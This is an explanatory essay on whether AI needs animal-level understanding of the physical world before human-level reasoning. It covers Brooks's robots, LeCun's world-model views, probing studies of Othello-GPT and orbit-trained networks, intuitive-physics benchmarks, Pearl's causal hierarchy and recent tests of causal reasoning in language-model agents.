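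Brooks told a story about engineers in the 1890s who are trying to invent artificial flight. They travel forward in time, spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747, and go home inspired to work on reclining seats and double-glazed windows. Brooks thought that AI researchers who studied chess and logic were also starting at the wrong end. The title of his 1990 paper, "Elephants Don't Play Chess", makes the point that an elephant can be intelligent in ways that deserve study even though it doesn't play chess.

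One of Brooks's robots, Herbert, wandered around the laboratory collecting empty drinks cans. It had no central plan and no map. When the arm found a can, it moved the hand until there was a finger on each side. A separate reflex closed the hand whenever something broke a beam of light between the fingers, and the arm drew back once the hand had closed. A person could therefore give Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. Brooks concluded that a robot does better to use the world as its own model, by looking again, than to store a description of it.

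LeCun's design depends on the kind of internal model that Brooks left out. Both agree that AI should start with animals, but their designs are nearly opposite because they disagree about what animals have in their heads.

The most recent programme of this kind is the embodied Turing test, which Zador, Escola, Richards and colleagues, including LeCun, proposed in *Catalyzing Next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). In Turing's original test, a machine must pass for a person in a written conversation. The embodied version compares an artificial animal with the real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Zador and colleagues wanted to shift attention from language and games to abilities that all animals share and have inherited from more than 500 million years of evolution.

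### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the argument out in full, but put together it goes roughly like this:

1. People share most of what makes them intelligent with other mammals, which also perceive objects, predict events, plan, and learn from experience.
2. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce these shared abilities and only a few million to add the rest.
3. The time evolution took is a good guide to how hard an ability is to build.
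4. The shared abilities are therefore the hard part, and human language and reasoning are a small addition.
5. Language and reasoning can work only on top of the shared abilities, in machines as well as in people.
6. Current machines lack the shared abilities.
7. Machines must therefore reach a dog's level before they reach a human's.

The first four steps are about difficulty, which is no reason to expect a particular order. If a dog's abilities are the hardest part of intelligence, developers might well get to them last. Moravec's figures fit that possibility, since computers surpassed people at arithmetic while still very poor at recognising a chair. The conclusion needs the fifth step, that reasoning depends on the abilities people share with animals, and that step has the least evidence.

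The history of life doesn't establish that animal-level intelligence must come first. Evolution had to produce it before mathematicians because every ancestor of a mathematician had to find food and avoid being eaten. A machine that engineers keep supplied with electricity doesn't have to survive in this way. Language models also start from text that contains the results of thousands of years of culture. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued on similar grounds that developers are building something more like ghosts than animals.

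The third step has its own problem, because researchers have been poor judges of what is hard. Moravec classed common-sense knowledge as hard, along with seeing and walking, but language models have since learned a good deal of it from text. Sutton told Patel that their success surprised him, because language had seemed different from other tasks. LeCun now says that language is "relatively simple because it has strong statistical properties" (quoted in Economist Writing Every Day, *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*), and in Seoul he said it had turned out to be easy for machines (IT之家). He may be right, but few people said so before the models worked. Anyone who now calls law or programming a thin layer on top of animal intelligence could also be judging in hindsight.

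### Three readings of "first"

People who say that animal-level intelligence comes first can mean that it is a necessary part of human-level AI, that it is the best starting point for research, or that developers must achieve it before they can reach human level.

LeCun seemed to treat animal-level intelligence as a necessary part of human-level intelligence when he spoke at the Viva Tech conference in Paris in June 2023. He said AI could pass the American bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn to do in ten minutes. According to Business Insider, he said there will be no human-level, dog-level or cat-level intelligence until machines can do this. TheWrap's *Dogs Are Smarter Than Current Artificial Intelligence, Meta AI Chief Says* quotes him as saying that "we are missing something really big". On this account, the lack of a single ability prevents all three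 levels of intelligence.

LeCun's regular examples include loading a dishwasher and a teenager learning to drive in 20 hours. They are good evidence that machines lacked something people have, but odd evidence about animal intelligence, since dogs can't do either task. Still, if human-level AI has to do everything people do, animal-level intelligence is a necessary part of it almost by definition. That doesn't establish whether it must be developed first.

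A more modest claim is that research should start with animal-level intelligence. LeCun told ZDNET in 2022 that machines did not yet have "as much common sense as a cat", and he asked why researchers didn't start there. He compared current methods to a ladder that will never reach the moon, however long it gets, and said the field needed to work out how to build rockets. His company is pursuing this strategy, and Dina describes its goal as machines that understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. Brooks, the embodied Turing test and most of what Sutton said also support this claim. Sutton conceded to Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it has always turned out badly. He speculated that researchers become psychologically locked in to it.

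Starting with animal-level intelligence has so far worked better for some goals than for others. Brooks's approach led to useful robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner sold by iRobot, a company he co-founded. It did not progress from insect-level intelligence to reasoning, as he had hoped it would. Systems that reason well came from language modelling, which he would have regarded as work on the aeroplane's seats rather than on flight. V-JEPA 2's success with cups is a reason to think that LeCun's version of the approach will do better at controlling robots. The animal route may still prove best, but even then a slower or more expensive route could also reach human-level AI.

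The claim about order is the boldest of the three, and the only one that could justify confidence that human-level AI is far off because nobody has built a machine as capable as a dog. LeCun himself weakened it when he told ZDNET it was "entirely possible" that fully self-driving cars would arrive without common sense. He said developers would have to "engineer the hell out of it" by mapping the whole world and programming the car's response to all kinds of unusual situations, and he expected such cars to be a temporary and brittle solution. But driving takes place in the physical world, where a dog's understanding ought to be most useful. If enough engineering can replace that understanding in driving, it is hard to see why a machine would need it to write software or check a contract.

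## What models learn about the physical world

People who argue that animal-level intelligence must come first assume that current machines lack a dog's grasp of objects and events. Whether that is true depends on what a network learns from being trained to predict. If Sutskever is right, a good enough predictor ends up with a model of whatever produced its data. Critics expect it to learn shortcuts instead, rules of thumb that work on familiar cases and fail on others. Researchers have looked for evidence inside the networks and in how they handle physical scenes.

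### Looking inside the network

As a network reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Probing is a way to find out whether those numbers contain a particular fact:

1. The researchers pick a fact they can check, such as whether a certain square on a game board is empty.
2. They run the network on many examples and record the activations at one layer.
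3. They train a small separate program, the probe, to work out the fact from the activations.
4. They test the probe on new examples.

A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so when it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the computation. A nonlinear probe is itself a small network. It can find facts that a linear probe misses, but it might be computing them itself.

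In 2023 Li and colleagues used probes to look for the state of the board inside Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. The network, which has 25 million parameters according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), was trained on lists of moves from random legal games and was never given the board or the rules. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent of squares, while linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent. This left some doubt about whether the network represented the board or the nonlinear probes computed it.

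Nanda and colleagues removed most of that doubt later the same year. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, a linear probe can read the board if researchers label the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This is a sensible way to store the position, since the same rules apply to whichever player moves next. Li's group had also altered the network's activations to represent a different board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on that board. This is better evidence than any probe's accuracy because it shows that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

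A probe's accuracy can be misleading on its own. Many discs never change colour, so anyone who knew only which player had played on each square could guess much of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a guess that ignores flips, and finds that the evidence for a world model is strongest when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Nanda's group also found that a probe can identify which discs a move has just flipped. The network therefore represents the effect of an action as well as the current position, which brings it close to a world model in LeCun's sense, though of a very small world.

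Researchers who study the insides of networks now use the term "world model" more loosely. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), they mean any internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. Later work has found such representations in networks that play chess. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that the language model Llama-2 represents the coordinates of cities and landmarks and the dates of historical events. A text predictor can evidently learn where places are without being explicitly trained to do so. But the locations of cities don't change from moment to moment, so this result gives little evidence about whether a model has learned what happens to a cup when a hand knocks it.

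The AI researcher Andrew Ng took Othello-GPT as support for the view that "LLMs build world models" and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this if "understanding" means using such a model in the area it covers. Forming a new representation of something unfamiliar is a separate ability, which probing a trained network cannot test.

### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

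Keyon Vafa of Harvard has led the best-known work on the other side. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa's group trained networks on taxi routes through New York and checked whether they had learned a consistent street map. If two routes reach the same junction on the way to the same destination, a network with a consistent map should allow the same continuations after both. A network trained on random routes scored 100 per cent when the group checked only the next turn, but 50 per cent on longer continuations. A network can therefore make legal turns without having a consistent map.

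The group also tested Othello-GPT by replacing some of its predicted moves with other legal ones. A version trained on random games continued almost perfectly, but a version trained on championship games failed immediately. Strong players reach only a narrow range of positions, so a network can predict their moves without learning the whole board. The famous result may therefore depend heavily on training with random games, which cover the possible positions far better than games between people do. Writing about the physical world is probably more like the championship games, because people leave out what everyone already knows.

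The group's next experiment imitated the history of astronomy. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, the same law also covers tides and cannonballs.

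Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its squared error in predicting a planet's next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming the planet had not moved. The team then gave the network a few examples of a new quantity and examined how it predicted the remaining values. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics would base these predictions on masses, relative positions and velocities. This one gave similar answers for very different situations, and its answers also differed between situations that were very similar.

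The team also trained the network further to predict the force, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law the network's answers followed. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance, so the pull on a planet would be the same wherever it was. When the answers came instead from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

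In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues had o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading language models of mid-2025, fill in forces for five solar systems. Most results were poor. But each model was given only ten known values per system and wasn't told they were forces, so this is weak evidence even about those models.

However, another result in the same paper suggests that Othello networks do learn something about the board that they can reuse. The team trained networks on a new task, deciding which colour had more discs. A network that had first learned to predict moves got 96 per cent right, compared with 75 per cent for the same design without that experience. The first network had clearly learned something useful about the board, although it scored no better than the untrained network on the team's own measures. The team also found that networks tend to confuse boards that allow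 the same legal moves, so they seem to learn as much of the board as their training requires.

### A reply from 2026

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure with planets to how Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. The network started with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, so it had to learn the layout of space from scratch, and it learned it poorly. More bins make this harder. In a simpler test with waves, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good layout when the number of bins doubled.

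Liu's team instead gave the network the actual coordinates and added a little random noise during training so that it would learn to correct for its own errors. It then learned Kepler's model. Linear probes could recover the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly from the network's activations, but the forces only roughly. Since the network received up to a hundred past positions, it could fit a curve to them and extend that curve.

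When the team let the network see only two positions, it could no longer do this. A standard approximation shows what it needed instead:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The third bends its path towards the sun, and calculating it requires the force of the sun's pull. A linear probe could now recover that force from the network with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. But the network that was given a hundred positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise.

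Training on prediction can produce either a Keplerian or a Newtonian model, depending on the network's input. Kepler's ellipses describe orbits correctly and are much better than a bundle of shortcuts, but they don't help predict a cannonball's path. The Newtonian result is also less general than it looks, because every planet in this dataset orbited the same sun. If the suns had different masses, as in Vafa's data, two positions wouldn't be enough to determine a sun's mass. The network would need more positions as input and might go back to fitting ellipses. A good next experiment would vary the suns' masses and then test the network on a new task. The work already supports one of LeCun's claims, that cutting a continuous quantity into tokens can make physics harder to learn.

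### Tests of surprise

Developmental psychologists use violation-of-expectation tests to find out what babies know. A baby watches one possible event and one impossible event, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen. Babies tend to look longer at what surprises them, so if they look longer at the impossible event, they probably expected the toy to still be there. For video models, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, LeCun and others applied this method to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They measured how far the model's predicted summary of the next frames was from the summary of the real ones, and concluded that the model had learned intuitive physics from video.

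V-JEPA models have done badly on *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder test of the same kind. It uses realistic scenes from a game engine, with moving shadows, objects that hide one another and sometimes a moving camera. In the impossible versions, an object might disappear, jump to another place, pass through something solid or change its properties. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and people score 96 per cent.

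Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had been trained on the wrong kind of video. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, they trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, and compared it with other networks on IntPhys 2.

| Network | Training video | Score |
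|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | the same 472 hours | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.7 million hours of mixed video | 52% |

The child's-eye video did not help, but its 472 hours are only about 3 per cent of the 16,000 waking hours in LeCun's calculation, so a full childhood of video might still make a difference. V-JEPA 2, which uses LeCun's own design, did hardly better than chance after training on more than a hundred times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake. That result is harder for LeCun to explain, because he thinks babies learn physics mostly by observation and his design has not yet managed to. Su and colleagues suggest that children may also need to move and see what their movements do.

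Part of the problem may be how surprise is measured. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. The model's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform. This is consistent with knowledge of gravity over the gap, but over the platform the error should have been higher when the ball passed through. The model may simply predict that moving things will keep moving. A single error threshold for impossible clips wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible ones, including every clip of a ball landing normally.

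*LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that the model's surprise rises when an object teleports. But teleporting also changes the picture suddenly, and the model may be responding to that rather than to the violation of physics. Changes of colour also affected the error, though they make no difference to the physics, which weakens the paper's evidence.

A network may encode information that its prediction error doesn't reflect, so Hristov and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell possible from impossible videos. With V-JEPA 2's activations, the probes were right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a network that had learned to reconstruct missing pixels. Both scores are far below 96 per cent. The difference between them slightly favours predicting summaries, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

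V-JEPA 2 does much better on some other tests. On a set of videos that test predictions of how events will turn out, it was right 73.2 per cent of the time and people were right 74.2 per cent of the time. But *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) found that the model's predictions differed from people's on 26.4 per cent of the videos, while people's predictions differed from each other's on only 4.8 per cent. The model was more accurate than people with linked objects and less accurate with dominoes. Similar average accuracy can therefore come from different methods, and the model's method might fail in situations that people handle easily.

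### Asking a model to film the outcome

Physics-IQ tests video generators on real experiments. It uses 66 set-ups, such as a tennis ball hitting a rubber duck, each filmed twice from three angles. A generator receives a description and either the beginning of a recording or a single frame from it, and must produce the next five seconds. A program compares where, when and how much things moved in the generated video and the real one. Real experiments never repeat exactly, so a generator gets full marks if its video matches the first take as closely as the second take does. If the two takes overlap by 60 per cent and the generated video overlaps the first take by 30 per cent, the generator gets half marks for overlap.

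In *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), Rädsch, Asano and colleagues audited the test and found problems in 57.6 per cent of its samples. Some descriptions were unclear or wrong, and some recordings contained movement unrelated to the experiment. In spring 2026, xAI's Grok Imagine scored highest of six generators on the corrected version, with 34.8 out of 100. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 26.5.

These scores depend on more than physics. With the original descriptions, Sora 2 scored only 15.7, partly because it kept moving the camera. A single run from October 2025 had scored 40.6 with the same descriptions, so the service seems to have got worse since. The test also penalises videos that show a different but physically possible outcome. Still, other tests also suggest that generators can make things look right without making them behave correctly. When *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) rated videos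 by asking questions about them, Sora 2 scored 0.95 out of 1 for showing the right objects but 0.69 for physics, and Google's Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68.

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer et al., 2025), co-written by three of the five creators of Physics-IQ, argues that video models can perform tasks they were not trained for ("zero-shot"). This could be true even if the models score poorly on Physics-IQ, because a model could solve many visual puzzles and still get the path of a splash wrong. The paper matters to the dispute with LeCun mainly as a sign that predicting video can teach a model skills beyond prediction itself, as predicting text did.

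### Frontier models in late 2026

Language models that process images have improved a great deal since the failures LeCun cited in 2024, but they still struggle with physical prediction when small differences in measurement matter. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026), published in November, tested 30 models on drawings of chain reactions. Each drawing shows people standing among ramps, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes, and the model must predict who dies if someone pushes the first ball. The drawings come in pairs that differ in one measurement, by just enough to change whether one person dies. In the first drawing of one pair, a seesaw's counterweight is 1.25 squares wide, and the seesaw tips over and its spikes hit a person. In the second, the counterweight is 1.5 squares wide and the seesaw stays put.

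A model that gives the same answer for both drawings scores 50 per cent on that person and gets no pairs right. The table gives results on 124 drawings, first without help and then with a written explanation of the calculation that decides the answer and the quantities it needs.

| Model | Deciding person, unaided | Deciding person, with calculation | Both drawings fully right, unaided | Both drawings fully right, with calculation |
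|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 72% | 82% | 34% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 92% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 70% | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 85% | 24% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 91% | 13% | 50% |

The models usually get the rough course of events right. On the full set of 854 drawings, four Claude models judged the people whose fate did not depend on the altered measurement correctly 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Misreading the drawings explains little of the models' difficulty, since the Claude models that Ferrara tested did hardly better with exact coordinates in text. Telling them which step to look at usually helped only a little. They could often do the calculation once somebody had written it out, but they didn't reliably work out which calculation the outcome depended on. They were also too confident. When the four Claude models put the chance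 of death at 80 per cent or more, or 20 per cent or less, for the person whose fate did depend on the measurement, they were right only 59 to 63 per cent of the time.

A July study, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), found a similar pattern in slightly older models without using pictures. It gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro invented laws of physics, including a world in which force equals mass times velocity. In the hardest world, the models were better at predicting the direction of a change than at calculating its size, though the study had only 45 trials. On *TriPhysBench* (2026), which sets physics problems based on videos, Gemini 3.6 Flash did best of six models, averaging 0.50 out of 1. That test did not include the newest models either.

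These puzzles don't quite test what LeCun means by a cat's understanding of the world, since a cat couldn't compare two counterweights. Many people would probably get such a puzzle wrong by eye too, but Ferrara did not test people. The models also had no tools. The systems claim allows for tools, and a language-model system could try to write and run a small simulation of each scene. If future models still fail these puzzles when they can run code, that would be stronger evidence against the claim.

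IntPhys 2 tests something closer to the kind of understanding in dispute, because people pass it without calculating anything. If a language-model system matched people on new videos, even when the colours, speeds and camera angles changed, it would refute LeCun's claim that predicting tokens fails to teach everyday physics. If a JEPA system did this first, while a token predictor trained on the same video stayed near 50 per cent, that would be the best evidence yet for his design.

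## Whether causes can be learned without acting

Su and colleagues suggest that children may need to act as well as watch, and there is a mathematical reason to take this seriously, for text as much as for video. Someone who only watches can learn which events go together, but usually can't tell from that alone what would happen if they changed something. Some critics of scaling have concluded that a model trained on recorded data can never learn about causes, however large it is.

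### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with examples from medicine. At the first level, seeing, a doctor asks what a symptom reveals about a disease. At the second, doing, a patient asks whether an aspirin will cure a headache. At the third, imagining, a patient whose headache went away after an aspirin asks whether it would have gone away without the aspirin.

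In Pearl's notation, P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody makes X happen. A shop's records give the first probability for prices and sales. But Pearl notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that sales data alone can't predict what doubling the price would do, because customers would react to the new price.

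Two quite different causal explanations can fit the same records exactly. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a medical treatment, illustrated below with 400 patients and a drug.

| Patients | Took the drug | Recovered | If everyone took it and it does nothing | If everyone took it and it cures some people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | Yes | Recover | Recover |
| 100 | Yes | No | Don't recover | Don't recover |
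| 100 | No | Yes | Recover | Recover |
| 100 | No | No | Don't recover | Recover |
| Total recoveries | | 200 | 200 | 300 |

In the records, half of the patients who took the drug recovered, and so did half of those who didn't. The drug may do nothing, in which case half would recover however many took it. Or it may be able to cure a quarter of the patients, none of whom took it, in which case three quarters would recover if everyone took it. A million more records in the same proportions wouldn't help anyone tell which is true. A randomised trial would, because some of the patients the drug can cure would be assigned to take it. If the drug can cure a quarter of patients, about 75 per cent of the treated group would recover, rather than 50.

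Records can even make a harmful drug look helpful. In another of their examples, 74 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 per cent of untreated patients. Yet only 25 per cent would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The drug looks helpful because doctors mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, who in this example all have a natural resistance to the disease.

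Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that the problem is general. Observations can never answer every question about interventions, and experiments can almost never answer every question about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose half the patients who take a drug in a trial survive, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug might have no effect on anyone, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. If a patient took it and died, no trial can establish whether that patient would have lived without it.

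The theorem limits a learner that has only observations and knows nothing about how they were produced. Causal assumptions get around this limit, but more data and computing power don't. For example, someone who knows that a coin toss decided who took the drug can work out its average effect from the records alone.

### The parrot argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) write in *Causal Parrots* that the theorem seems to "disprove the scaling hypothesis", but they also describe how a model could learn causal facts from text that states them. A scientist could study how altitude affects temperature by taking measurements on many mountains. A language model can instead be trained on a Wikipedia article that explains the effect. The causal fact is then part of the data, and the model can learn it the same way it learns any other common phrase.

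They conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the training text contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. If they are right, a language model is a "causal parrot" and would fail whenever nobody had written the answer down.

Zečević and colleagues think that proving the conjecture directly is infeasible or at least extremely difficult, because it would mean tracing each answer to its source in the training data, so they tested the models' answers instead. GPT-3 got 45 per cent right on a set of 20 questions, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-4 got all 20 right, but it may have seen some of them in training, because an earlier version of the paper was already public.

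Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions that used made-up words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Nobody had written about what a Quab causes, so the model can't have been reciting a fact. It may have learned the form of the argument from text, but learning a form of argument that works for any subject goes well beyond parroting.

Sutton makes a similar objection based on his contrast between what people say and what happens. He told Patel that language models have no "ground truth", because a model in a conversation doesn't predict the user's reply and so has no prediction to check against it. Patel objected that a model will predict what the user is likely to say next if asked.

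The contrast is also less sharp than Sutton suggests. The results a chemist reports in a paper depend on what happened in the flask, so a model that predicts those results well is also predicting the experiment. But if the chemist misreported the result, the model learns the mistake, and it can't check the result by reading alone.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that learning passively is different from learning only from observations. Someone who reads a scientific paper learns passively, but the data still come from an experiment. Internet text contains many descriptions of people changing something and seeing what happened, from clinical trials to programmers' accounts of how they found a bug. The causal hierarchy theorem does not apply to such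 text in the same way as it would to data on patients who chose their own treatment.

They also asked whether a system could learn to experiment by watching somebody else do it. In their main test, five variables affected one another in a pattern that changed every time. An expert program altered each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to raise one variable as far as possible. They trained a network only to imitate records of the expert's actions.

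In none of those records did variable D affect variable E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E, and asked it to raise E. It experimented, found the connection and got close to the highest possible score. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value so far. So the network had learned a method for finding out which variables affect which, and had not just memorised the answers, although it still had to run its own experiments in each new system.

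The team also tested Chinchilla, which had learned only by predicting text. In a game described in words, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features secretly determined which object earned a reward. The player could change an object's features and see whether picking it up earned the reward. After four worked examples in which the deciding feature was always one of the same two, Chinchilla could identify the third feature when that one decided the reward. It succeeded only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers had selected examples that worked well on familiar cases.

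The experiments used small, simple worlds with few possible actions, and Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also train by acting to do better. But the results refute the general claim that a passive learner can only repeat causal facts it has already encountered.

### What a capable agent must contain

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what a system must have learned if it performs well, regardless of how it was trained.

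*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that keeps making good decisions after its environment changes. In one example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients at random, so making good decisions from the start requires knowing how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

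They prove that any agent that copes with a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's decisions. An investigator mixes different changes in varying proportions and notes where the agent's best decision switches. From enough of these switching points, the investigator can work out which variables affect which, and how strongly. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model is slightly wrong.

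The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every part of the environment that affects the outcome, which no real system does. It also covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, such as classifying an image, though Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended to others. It doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If the training data aren't enough to determine what causes what, no agent trained on them can be this robust. This gives the critics a better argument than the comparison with parrots, because it predicts that a learner with the wrong kind of data will fail when conditions change.

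A later theorem covers agents that do act on the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve many different goals, each made up of several steps, must contain a model that predicts the results of its actions. Suppose nobody knows how often a robot's push tips over a cup. An investigator could offer the robot a choice of two goals: tip the cup at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or more than 60 times. A competent robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. By changing the number 60 and seeing where the choice switches, the investigator can estimate the probability from the robot's choices alone. The error is at most

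√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability of the result, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For a result with a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most 0.24 with goals of 11 steps and at most 0.07 with goals of 101 steps. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore have an accurate model. An agent that only aims for the next step needs no model, which may be why Brooks's can-collecting robot managed without one.

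The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see all of them, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities never change. Most of these assumptions fail in a real kitchen. In a small simulation, however, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

A predictive model of this kind may still leave some causes undecided. For example, if an agent can warm a room only by switching on a heater, the temperature and the thermometer reading always rise together, so the agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know only when something breaks that pattern, as when somebody holds a match to the thermometer and raises the reading without warming the room. An agent therefore needs more causal knowledge to cope with changed conditions than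 to pursue new goals under the old ones.

LeCun could cite these theorems to support his view that machines need world models. But the theorems hold for any design, so a language-model system that met their conditions would also have to contain a world model, even if nobody had built one in.

### Questions that come with all the facts

Whether current systems reason about causes has to be tested, and the early tests were less informative than they looked. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues reported record scores for language models on causal-reasoning tests, but much of that work concerned real-world causes, which a model could have read about.

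Jin and colleagues released CLadder the same year to test formal reasoning instead. A program generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels, about 10,000 in the usual set. Each question describes which variables affect which and gives the necessary probabilities. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that both projects measured how well a model carries out an inference when the question supplies all the information required. Scientists usually have to work out what information is missing.

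Early models did little better than chance on CLadder, while recent reasoning models often score above 90 per cent. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that this improvement may be very weak evidence of causal reasoning. For many questions about the effect of an intervention, comparing the first two probabilities in the text nearly always gives the right answer, so a model could get them right even if it confused observing something with intervening on it. A random forest, a simple statistical method that cannot reason, scored 87 per cent when trained on superficial features of the questions.

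Clarke and colleagues then deleted the descriptions of what affects what, which left the questions with no definite answer. The scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong. On CounterBench, a similar test from a different team, the leading models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, no better than chance.

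They conclude that CLadder questions were probably in the models' training data and that the models learned the questions' quirks. This is plausible, since the questions have been public for years. But in their own tests the random forest scored 79 per cent on CounterBench, far above the language models, so the language models can't be relying on quite the same shortcuts as the random forest. Either way, a high CLadder score is poor evidence of causal reasoning.

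### Systems that run their own experiments

A better test makes the system find the evidence for itself. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) gave language-model agents simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and hospital wards, whose output had fallen. Each system had about 25 controls, and the agent could run 15 experiments before recommending a repair. The names and descriptions were realistic, but the researchers had assigned the causal roles at random, so a model could not work out the answer from what it had read about greenhouses.

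A repair counted as a success if it achieved at least 90 per cent of the possible improvement. The table gives the success rates for some of the faults.

| What makes the fault difficult | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting affects the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| The correlation points the wrong way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
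| There are two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The cases in the second row are misleading in the same way as the drug that looked helpful but was harmful. GPT-6 Astra usually avoided the mistake, which requires more than reading off correlations. But when the agents also had to explain the cause, Astra succeeded in only 43 per cent of all cases, Sol in 32 per cent and Opus in 17 per cent.

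The agents did much better when they were given the question to investigate. In separate tasks that named the cause and effect, nine of 17 models got at least 96 per cent right with one or more of the set-ups. On the repairs, the two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction about 90 per cent of the time, but only about half of their attempts included a working repair. In the other attempts, they had usually missed a second control or the right dose.

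Some of this was due to poor record-keeping, because the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Astra was given the full history, its rate of repairs with a correct explanation rose from 41 to 56 per cent.

Astra repaired 53 per cent of the systems, only slightly more than the 51 per cent repaired by a simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them. But the test had deliberately removed the agents' main advantage, their knowledge. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with programs rather than with human engineers, so it is unclear how well a person would have done.

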